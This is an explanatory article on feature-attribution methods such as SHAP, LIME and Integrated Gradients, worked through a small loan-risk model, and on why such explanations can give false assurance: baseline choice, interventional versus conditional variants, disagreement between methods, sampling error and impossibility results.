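# False assurance from feature-attribution explanations such as SHAP

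## What is a feature attribution, and how is it computed?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for its part in that prediction. For example, if a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 70%, an attribution might assign 21 of those percentage points to a low income and 16 to a missed payment. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017. Fraud analysts, lenders and doctors now see attributions beside a model's score, usually as a bar chart, and they often infer more from the chart than its numbers support. The result is false assurance, which is confidence in a model or a decision that the explanation creates but does not justify.

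### Why people wanted explanations of single predictions

A predictive model is a function, written f, that takes a list of facts about a case, called features, and returns a number. For a bank assessing a loan applicant, the features might be income, missed payments and years in the current job. Training fits f to past cases whose outcomes the bank knows. The bank then enters a new applicant's values, written x, and obtains one prediction, f(x). It may use a threshold to turn the prediction into a decision, for instance by refusing everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 40%.

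Some models are simple enough that anyone can follow how they get from x to f(x). A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. But *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (Molnar, 2023) notes that the most accurate models for tabular data are often ensembles of many decision trees. A full printout of such an ensemble would tell the applicant almost nothing about why she got 70%. Feature attribution is an attempt to explain her result without explaining the whole model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the task narrowly, as decomposing a single prediction into one contribution per feature. The result is a local explanation because it concerns only one case.

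In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that people need reasons when deciding whether to act on a prediction and whether to deploy a model. In their example of a model that diagnoses flu, the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about the disease. For deployment decisions, they pointed out that good accuracy on test data can mislead. In an example from earlier work, patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the outcome in both the training and the test data. A model that exploits such a leak looks accurate until it is used on new patients. The leak would be very hard to spot from the data and predictions alone, but an explanation with "patient ID" near the top would reveal it.

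Molnar also describes what people do when they get no reasons for a prediction. Sepsis Watch, Duke University's warning system for hospital patients, displayed only a risk score. Doctors who saw no sign of sepsis asked the nurses monitoring the alarms what they had noticed. The nurses had only the score and some patient data, so they put together their own explanations from the charts. One nurse assumed that the model used particular words in the medical record, although its developers had not trained it on text.

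### From Shapley's rule to SHAP

SHAP is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a joint gain or cost among people whose contributions depend on who else takes part. Molnar explains it with a $51 taxi ride home for Alice, Bob and Charlie. Alice adds $15 to the fare if she gets in first and $3 if only Charlie is already in the taxi. If Bob is already in, with or without Charlie, she adds nothing, because she and Bob live together. Shapley's rule averages what each passenger adds over every order in which the three could get in. There are six orders, so Alice's share is (15 + 15 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 0) / 6 = $5.50. Bob pays $15.50 and Charlie pays $30, so the three shares add up to the full fare.

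SHAP applies the rule to a model by treating the features as passengers and the prediction as the fare. Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other cases, which make up the background distribution. For any set S of features, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and all the others take values from the background. If S is empty, v(S) is the model's average output over the background, which is called the base value. If S contains all d features, v(S) is the prediction f(x).

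The SHAP value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the amount that feature i adds once the features in S are in place. The fraction in front is a weight. Of the d! possible orders, it is the share in which exactly the features in S come before i. In words, a SHAP value is the average change in the model's expected output when feature i joins, over all orders in which the features can join.

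Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko proposed this use of Shapley's rule in 2010, but few people used it at first. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named it SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and introduced a new way to estimate the values. Their open-source library, also called shap, did much to spread the method. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes methods of this type as the de facto standard for feature attribution.

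### A loan application, worked in full

Take a very small model of default risk, in percent:

f = 10 + 20a + 10b + 30ab

Here a = 1 means that the applicant has a low income, and b = 1 means that she has missed a payment; otherwise each is 0. The term 30ab is an interaction, so the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. A missed payment adds 10 points if the applicant has a good income and 40 if she has a low one. The model has four possible outputs: 10 with neither problem, 20 with a missed payment alone, 30 with a low income alone, and 70 with both. In the background, each feature equals 1 half the time, independently of the other, so the four kinds of applicant are equally common.

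The applicant has a = b = 1 and gets a prediction of 70. Her SHAP values require four averages:

- With no feature fixed, v = (10 + 20 + 30 + 70) / 4 = 32.5. This is the base value.
- With a fixed at 1 and b left to vary, v = (30 + 70) / 2 = 50.
- With b fixed at 1 and a left to vary, v = (20 + 70) / 2 = 45.
- With both fixed, v = 70.

Two features can join in two orders. If low income joins first, it adds 50 − 32.5 = 17.5, and the missed payment then adds 70 − 50 = 20. If the missed payment joins first, it adds 45 − 32.5 = 12.5, and low income then adds 70 − 45 = 25. The averages are the SHAP values:

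φ(low income) = (17.5 + 25) / 2 = 21.25

φ(missed payment) = (20 + 12.5) / 2 = 16.25

Their sum is 37.5, which is the distance from the base value of 32.5 to the prediction of 70.

When each feature enters first, one adds 17.5 points to the output and the other adds 12.5. These sum to 30, but the two features together add 37.5. The remaining 7.5 points come from their interaction, and Shapley's rule splits them equally, 3.75 to each. A reader who sees only the final attributions, 21.25 and 16.25, can't tell that the model contains an interaction.

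SHAP values have four useful properties. They sum to the prediction minus the base value, which game theorists call efficiency and Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They are symmetric, meaning that two features that add the same amount to every possible set receive the same value. In the loan model, if the weights 20 and 10 were both 15, each feature would get 18.75. A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero. The loan model doesn't use the applicant's phone number, so the phone number would get a SHAP value of 0 if it were independent of the other features in the background data. SHAP values are also additive, meaning that the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. Shapley proved that no other rule of division has all four properties, and Lundberg and Lee obtained a similar uniqueness result for feature attributions from a slightly different list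 of properties.

The uniqueness is weaker support than it sounds because it holds only for a given v, and v includes the choice of background. A different background would give the same applicant different values. The properties are also conditions for dividing a total fairly, and a fair division may not answer the question a loan applicant or a doctor has.

Two features required four averages. With d features there are 2ᵈ sets to evaluate, which is more than a billion for thirty features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the exact computation as NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every model. TreeSHAP avoids evaluating every set by using the branching paths of decision trees, and is fast enough for large tree ensembles. Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of the sets and fits a regression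 to the results. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Even a feature with a very large weight therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for an applicant who is average on it.

### LIME, gradients and heat maps

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one case with a simpler model that people can read. In the procedure Ribeiro and colleagues describe, LIME first represents the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent. The parts are words for a text and super-pixels (patches of similar, adjoining pixels) for an image, where absent patches are greyed out. LIME then makes many altered copies of the case by removing parts at random, runs the original model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original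 case. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, using a limited number of parts (ten in several of their experiments). The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

The loan model is small enough to show the last step. Suppose the applicant's case has weight 1, the two cases that differ from it in one feature have weight 1/2 each, and the case that differs in both has weight 1/4. The best-fitting linear model is then −3.3 + 40a + 30b, so LIME would report 40 for low income and 30 for the missed payment. These figures are larger than the SHAP values partly because a coefficient measures the change from 0 to 1, while a SHAP value measures the distance from an average that lies in between. The linear model gives the applicant 66.7 instead of 70 because it adds a separate term for each feature and cannot reproduce their interaction.

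Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even in the immediate neighbourhood of a case, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. Faithfulness here means how correctly an explanation describes what the model does. They suggested estimating it from the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user. They also warned that features that matter near one case may not matter to the model overall. A year later, Lundberg and Lee linked LIME to SHAP by proving that a regression of LIME's kind returns exactly the Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights and has no limit on complexity. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and do not produce Shapley values.

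Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, is a method for neural networks. It moves in a straight line from a baseline (a single fixed reference input, such as an all-black image) to the actual input, averages the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

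where x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. An image heat map is a way to display attributions: it colours each pixel or region by its number, so that the parts of an X-ray or a photograph with the highest attributions glow. Some heat maps show the output of Integrated Gradients or LIME, and others, such as those of the Grad-CAM family, come from gradients inside the network.

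### Reading the charts

Most people see SHAP values in one of three standard charts. One of these, the waterfall chart, explains a single prediction. According to SHAP's documentation page *waterfall plot*, the chart starts at the bottom with the base value, and each row moves the running total right with a red bar or left with a blue one until it reaches the prediction at the top. Grey text beside each feature's name gives that feature's value in this case. The chart shows ten rows by default, and if there are more features than rows, the least influential ones share a single row.

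For the loan applicant, the chart would start at 32.5. A red bar for the missed payment would extend to 48.75, and another for low income would extend from there to 70. The value 48.75 comes from the averaging and does not correspond to any prediction. Applicants with a missed payment and an unknown income average 45 in this model, as computed above. The documentation's example model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 in the 1990s. Oddly, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the prediction for one person. According to the documentation, a waterfall chart covers only one case, so it cannot show what effect a different capital gain would have had.

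A beeswarm plot puts many local explanations into one picture and so serves as a global summary. Each feature has a row, and each case is one dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value and its colour is the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values. The four kinds of loan applicant would produce these dots:

| Applicant | Prediction | SHAP value, income | SHAP value, payment record |
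|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, missed payment | 70 | +21.25 | +16.25 |
| Low income, no missed payment | 30 | +13.75 | −16.25 |
| Good income, missed payment | 20 | −21.25 | +8.75 |
| Good income, no missed payment | 10 | −13.75 | −8.75 |

In the income row, two red dots would lie to the right of zero and two blue ones to the left. Red on the right means that a high value of the feature (here a = 1, a low income) goes with a higher prediction. The two red dots have different SHAP values, even though both belong to people with a low income, because the interaction makes the contribution of income depend on the payment record.

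Readers may not notice that the order of the rows is a choice. By default, the library ranks features by mean absolute SHAP value, which is 17.5 for income and 12.5 for the payment record, so income comes first. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, this ranking favours features with a broad average influence over those that rarely matter but have a large effect when they do, and ranking by the largest absolute value is an alternative. A rare medical condition that decides the prediction for a handful of patients could appear far down the default list.

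A scatter plot, or dependence plot, shows how one feature's attribution varies across cases, which a single waterfall chart does not show. According to SHAP's *scatter plot* page, each dot is one prediction, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis.

### Units

The loan model gives its output in percent, so its SHAP values are in percentage points. Many real charts use another unit. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles, SHAP by default explains the output in log-odds, before it is converted to a probability. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). This default can confuse users. In 2018, a user named asstergi asked on the library's GitHub page why the base value and output in his chart were both outside the range 0 to 1, and learned that they were in log-odds.

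The confusion matters because a log-odds value has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. A SHAP value of 0.4 multiplies the odds by e^0.4, or about 1.49. Starting from a probability of 10%, the odds rise from 0.111 to 0.166 and the probability rises by about 4 points, to 14%. Starting from 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 1.49 and the probability rises by about 10 points, to 60%. An analyst therefore can't convert the bars of a log-odds chart to percentage points one at a time, because each bar's effect on the probability depends on the running total before it. To get percentage points, the analyst has to compute SHAP values for the probability itself.

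### What readers infer from the numbers

A SHAP value, correctly computed and read in the right unit, describes one prediction relative to one background. Readers commonly draw three further conclusions from it. First, they infer how the model would respond to other inputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees that the SHAP value for age is negative for a heart patient of 43 and zero for one of 53, and concludes that the model would give the younger patient a higher risk if he were older. Second, readers infer causes in the world, for instance that missed payments cause defaults, although Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that users rarely state. Third, they infer that the decision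 is correct because the reasons look sensible. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, carry out 3,735 case reviews, explanations raised the reviewers' confidence, but none of the eight versions of Shapley values tested made their decisions more accurate.

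## Why can two attributions of the same prediction disagree?

To compute SHAP values, the analyst has to choose what replaces an absent feature, and different replacements give different SHAP values for the same prediction. Attributions can also disagree because they come from different methods, from software that uses random sampling, or from different models that fit the data equally well.

### The comparison group

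The loan applicant with a low income and a missed payment had SHAP values of 21.25 and 16.25 against a background with all four kinds of applicant in equal numbers. If the bank instead uses a single applicant with neither problem (a = b = 0) as the baseline, an absent feature takes the value 0. Low income then adds 20 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second, an average of 35. The missed payment adds 10 points if first and 40 if second, an average of 25. If the background contains only applicants with both problems, replacing her values with theirs changes nothing, so both SHAP values are 0.

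| Comparison group | Base value | Low income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant with neither problem | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| All four kinds, equally common | 32.5 | 21.25 | 16.25 |
| Low-income applicants, half with a missed payment | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Applicants with both problems | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Every row correctly divides up the distance from a different base value to the same prediction of 70. In the row for low-income applicants, income has a value of 0 because the applicant has the same income as everyone in the comparison group. That 0 is easy to misread as a sign that the model ignores income, when a low income actually raises the predicted risk by 20 points or more.

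Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat this dependence on the baseline as useful. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation can focus on things she could change, such as getting a high school diploma. They also prove that, for a fixed baseline, the Shapley calculation is the only method with a certain list of properties, one of which is that changing units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the attributions. But someone has to choose the baseline, and the reader has to keep it in mind. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than the others, and suggest averaging over many in that case.

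### Interventional and conditional SHAP

Choosing a background does not settle how to draw values from it. Interventional SHAP draws the absent features regardless of the values of the present ones. Conditional SHAP draws absent features that fit the present ones. The two definitions of v(S) are

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

where x_S is the applicant's values for the features in S, X is a random case from the background, and X_rest is that case's values for the other features. If people with low incomes miss more payments, conditional SHAP fills in a missing payment record from low-income applicants only, while interventional SHAP fills it in from everyone. Terminology varies between papers. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, discussed below, calls the conditional version "observational", and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*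 (2025) uses "interventional" for a version that draws absent features from a causal model of the data.

A small model shows the difference. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the output depends only on x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the case (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the base value is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

- Under interventional SHAP, fixing x₁ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Fixing x₂ does nothing, because the method still draws x₁ at random. The SHAP values are 0.5 and 0.
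- Under conditional SHAP, knowing that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1. Whichever feature joins first adds 0.5, and the other then adds nothing. The SHAP values are 0.25 and 0.25.

With independent features, the conditional and interventional versions agree, as Sarpong and Commey note. When features are dependent, "SHAP values" could mean either version, and the name of the software may not settle which. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that Kernel SHAP computes an interventional approximation. TreeSHAP exists in both forms. Kumar and colleagues describe a conditional form that counts how many training cases reach each leaf of a tree, whereas *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes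 TreeSHAP's 2020 implementation as interventional. The leaf-counting form cannot credit a feature that appears in no tree, so it would not give x₂ its 0.25.

### True to the model or true to the data?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right version of SHAP depends on the question. Interventional SHAP suits questions about a particular model, and conditional SHAP suits questions about the data the model learned from.

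The main argument for interventional SHAP is that a feature the model does not use should get zero attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a fairness audit of a model that does not use a banned feature. Conditional SHAP may still give that feature a large value, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. Seven of its ten features had no influence on the output, yet conditional SHAP gave them nonzero attributions. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional SHAP gave it a nonzero attribution because it correlates with the inputs. They suggest that such attributions might reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive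 feature that its developers left out.

Chen and colleagues also compared the two versions on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test measured the same quantity that the interventional ranking is based on. Their model was linear in log-odds, and for a linear model the interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the output falls when a feature is set to its average.

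Kumar and colleagues object that interventional SHAP runs the model on impossible inputs. In their example, a model has three features, and the third is the product of the first two. When interventional SHAP keeps the first two and draws the third from another case, the third no longer equals their product. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, but interventional SHAP still includes those outputs in its average.

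Interventional SHAP can give very different attributions to two models that agree on every case that can occur. In the copied-feature example, f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂) are two such models, because the added term is zero whenever x₁ = x₂. But interventional SHAP also evaluates them at (1, 0), which cannot occur and where g outputs 11. Both models predict 1 for (1, 1), but the SHAP values are 0.5 and 0 for f, and 3 and −2.5 for g.

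Chen and colleagues support conditional SHAP with an experiment on gene data. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP spread credit across each group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP's did. But interventional SHAP did about as well when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated features. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. The experiment supports spreading credit when researchers are looking for candidate genes, but it does not show that they need conditional SHAP to do so.

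Conditional SHAP is also hard to estimate, because it needs an average prediction for every set of known features, and few past cases match the applicant on several features at once. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case, in which each of the applicant's values is unique in the training data, so any one of them identifies her. The first feature added is credited with the whole difference from the base value, and the rest add nothing. Because SHAP averages over all orders and each feature comes first equally often, all features get equal attributions regardless of how the model uses them. Averaging over similar cases avoids this, but the results then depend on how similar a case must be to be included.

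Kumar and colleagues raise the further problem that a redundant feature changes the other attributions. Suppose the bank's data record the missed payment twice, under two names, and the analyst counts both as features. With the original background, conditional SHAP gave 21.25 to low income and 16.25 to the missed payment. With the duplicate included, it gives 22.5 to low income and 7.5 to each copy of the missed payment. The missed payment now looks a third as important as income on the chart, although the model's predictions have not changed.

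Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, and some researchers have tried to avoid it. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) combines the model's output with the density of the data, but the resulting attributions no longer add up to a difference between predictions. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses causal knowledge. Chen and colleagues argue persuasively that the choice of version should depend on the question, and an applicant who asks about the bank's model needs the interventional one. But interventional values reflect the whole model, including its predictions for applicants who could not exist.

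### Different methods

Two methods can disagree even when they share a baseline and compute everything exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f = (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (5, 1), where the output is 216. Shapley's rule assigns 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, while Integrated Gradients assigns 180 and 36. The results differ because Shapley's rule switches one feature at a time from its baseline value to its actual value, whereas Integrated Gradients moves both together.

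*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees did not expect the raw numbers to match, but they counted it as a disagreement if two methods picked different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One described a loan denial for which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against. This person would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. The model and the applicant were the same, so the data scientist's trust depended only on the choice of method.

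Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, news text and images. On a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. On news text, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over patches of pixels. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

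Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. A plain gradient measures how sensitive the model is to a small change in a feature, whereas an Integrated Gradients value also depends on how far the feature is from its baseline, so the two can rank the same features differently.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered, often because of its theory or because it was common for tabular data. In 32% of cases, they chose an explanation because it matched their intuition better. This favours plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what its reader already expects. It also makes the explanation much less useful as a check, since the reader discards the version that might have exposed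 a problem.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed either a personal rule of thumb for resolving disagreements or no way to resolve them. The percentage comes from only 14 people who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had a rule of thumb, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This might make explanations less confusing for analysts, but agreement is limited evidence that they are faithful to the model. On the loan model, for example, LIME and SHAP both rank low income above the missed payment, and both leave out the interaction between these two features.

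### Random sampling

Kernel SHAP and LIME usually work from random samples, so two runs on the same case can give different attributions. In the loan model, low income adds 17.5 points in one order of the features and 25 in the other. If an analyst estimates income's attribution by averaging over n random orders, the standard error is 3.75/√n points, which is 3.75 for one order and about 0.4 for a hundred. With a single order, there is an even chance that the missed payment gets a larger attribution than income, 20 points to 17.5.

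Repeated estimates of conditional SHAP values can vary more when features are correlated. Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate 20 times for a linear model with three features. The estimates did not vary when the features were independent, but they converged more slowly as the correlation rose.

Sampling error is the easiest source of disagreement to reduce. The analyst can repeat the calculation to see how much the values move, then take more samples or use an exact method. Sampling error does not explain the disagreement between methods that Krishna and colleagues found. They calculated exact Shapley values for the defendants, using all 128 subsets of the seven features, and ran the other methods that rely on sampling until extra samples made little difference.

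### Equally accurate models

Retraining can also change an attribution without changing the prediction. Suppose that, in the bank's records, everyone with a low income has also missed a payment and nobody else has. The original model, 10 + 20a + 10b + 30ab, then makes the same predictions as 10 + 60a or 10 + 60b for every applicant on record. If half the applicants have both problems, the base value is 40 for all three models. Interventional SHAP gives our applicant 17.5 for income and 12.5 for the missed payment under the original model, 30 and 0 under 10 + 60a, and 0 and 30 under 10 + 60b. Conditional SHAP gives 15 and 15 for all three models, because it uses only the predictions for cases that occur.

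Features in real data are rarely exact copies of each other, but strong correlation has a similar effect. A model that relies on one of two strongly correlated features fits the data about as well as a model that relies on the other, and which model training produces may depend on the random seed.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when models in a class disagree about the order of correlated features. Their theorem concerns global rankings, such as those by mean absolute SHAP value. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model in the class, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group,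 two models in the class rank them in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first. If it is also stable, it puts that feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, and then it is obvious that no single order fits both. The practical question is how often retraining produces such models. Caraker and colleagues argue that such reversals are unavoidable when two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favours neither, in which case each order should come up half the time. Income and missed payments are unlikely to be interchangeable in that sense. In the preprint's simulations, the reversals disappear at a correlation of 0.7 once the two features' true effects differ modestly.

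Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 tree ensembles on each with different random seeds. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of correlated features was ranked in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest. Part of that rise is to be expected, because datasets with more features have more pairs, and a dataset may count as unstable because of a single pair far down the ranking. Some reversals also matter little, such as that of "worst perimeter" and "worst area" in breast cancer data, which had a correlation of 0.98 and a reversal rate of 48% but both describe size.

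There are other reasons to be cautious about the preprint. Its authors are independent researchers and its title page names no journal or conference, so it is safest to assume it has not been peer-reviewed. It also contradicts itself in places. For example, for features with a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, one table gives a reversal rate of 48% and another gives 0%. The authors checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. They also claim that conditional SHAP still has the problem when two features have equal effects. Their argument requires a model that gives the two features different conditional attributions, and no such model exists when the features are exact copies, as in the bank's records above.

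One proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their global attributions, and report ties between features that the models rank in different orders. This is sensible for someone who wants to know which features generally help predict default. It is less helpful to an applicant, because the bank scored her with one model. If that model relies entirely on income, reporting a tie between income and payment record misdescribes it.

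## What does one attribution tell you about other inputs?

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would change the result, and the bank may want to know how its model treats people like her. Readers easily assume that a chart of SHAP values answers both questions, but the SHAP formula computes neither answer. The errors in this section occur even when the values are computed exactly for one model with a fixed, well-chosen background.

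### Changing one feature

The applicant with a low income and a missed payment has a predicted risk of 70%, with SHAP values of 21.25 for income and 16.25 for the missed payment. If she had a good income instead (a = 0, b = 1), the model's output would be 20, a fall of 50 points. If she had a low income but no missed payment, the output would be 30, a fall of 40 points. A reader could easily mistake the SHAP values for these changes and expect a good income to lower her risk only to 48.75%.

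The mistake could affect what she does next. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 40%. Either change alone would get her the loan, but subtracting one SHAP value leaves her predicted risk at 48.75% or 53.75%, so she would conclude that she has to fix both problems.

Her SHAP value for income is much smaller than 50 partly because it compares her with an average applicant, whose income is halfway between low and good. Also, one of the two orders adds income while the payment record is still unknown, so only half of the interaction counts.

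We see the full 50-point drop only if we recompute all her SHAP values after the change. With a good income, her value for income drops by 42.5, from +21.25 to −21.25, and her value for the missed payment drops by 7.5, from 16.25 to 8.75. Using 16.25 for a better-paid applicant with the same missed payment would therefore nearly double the correct value of 8.75.

No other way of dividing the total would solve this. Made separately, the two changes lower the prediction by 50 and 40 points, a total of 90, but together they lower it by only 60. Fixing either problem first removes the 30 points of interaction, so adding the separate effects counts those points twice. When features interact like this, numbers that add up to the total effect cannot also equal the effect of each change by itself.

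Similar errors occur in models with a single feature, where there are no interactions. The SHAP value is the model's output minus the base value. Let f = x², with background values of 1 and 7. The base value is (1 + 49) / 2 = 25, which is also the output at x = 5, so the attribution at 5 is 0. Yet moving from 5 to 6 raises the output by 11. An attribution of zero therefore does not mean that the feature has no effect.

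A positive attribution also does not necessarily mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. Let f(x) = 10 − (x − 3)², with background values of 0 and 6. The output is 1 at both background values and 9 at x = 4, so the attribution at x = 4 is +8. Increasing x from 4 to 5 nevertheless lowers the output by 3, because the function peaks at x = 3.

Researchers have made the first of these mistakes in published work. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups of patients die. But suppose a criterion lowers the ratio by 0.1 if it is applied first and raises it by 0.1 if it is applied after another criterion. Its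 Shapley value is zero, although it changes the ratio in both cases. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives more examples of relevant features with a SHAP value of exactly 0, including some with continuous inputs and outputs.

### A general result

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such failures are possible for any case and any feature, provided the model could be moderately complex. They treat the reader as someone using a statistical test to choose between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value, for instance that the output rises or that the output falls. The test turns the attribution into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis.

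Specificity is the probability that the reader keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. A reader who ignores the attribution and rejects with a fixed probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. These add up to 1, and according to the theorem no test based on the attribution can do better:

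specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete, or efficient, if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value. In an additive model, which is a sum of functions of single features, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model.

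Two more assumptions concern the background and the model. The background must include some values of the feature outside the interval the reader is asking about, and a single training case with such a value is enough. The class of possible models must include functions that behave as hypothesised inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. Moderately sized neural networks can represent such functions.

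The proof works by bending the model outside the interval. Suppose that the case is x = 5, the background values are 1 and 9, and the reader wants to know what happens between 4 and 6. Two models, A and B, connect the following points with straight lines:

| Input x | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Output of B | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Models A and B both predict 5 and have a base value of 3, so the attribution is +2 for both. But A's output rises between 4 and 6, while B's falls. A test that receives only the +2 must reject "the output rises" with the same probability τ for both models. Its specificity is at most 1 − τ because of A, and its sensitivity is at most τ because of B.

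Bilodeau and colleagues can combine any behaviour inside the interval with any attribution by adjusting the outer lines, so a large attribution is no more reliable than a small one as evidence about that behaviour. They apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. The other is the search for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not influence the diagnosis. They prove the theorem only for interventional SHAP, but expect a similar result for conditional SHAP.

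A plain gradient does better if the change is small enough, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the original input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also depend on outputs far from that input, so they don't become more reliable when the change is tiny.

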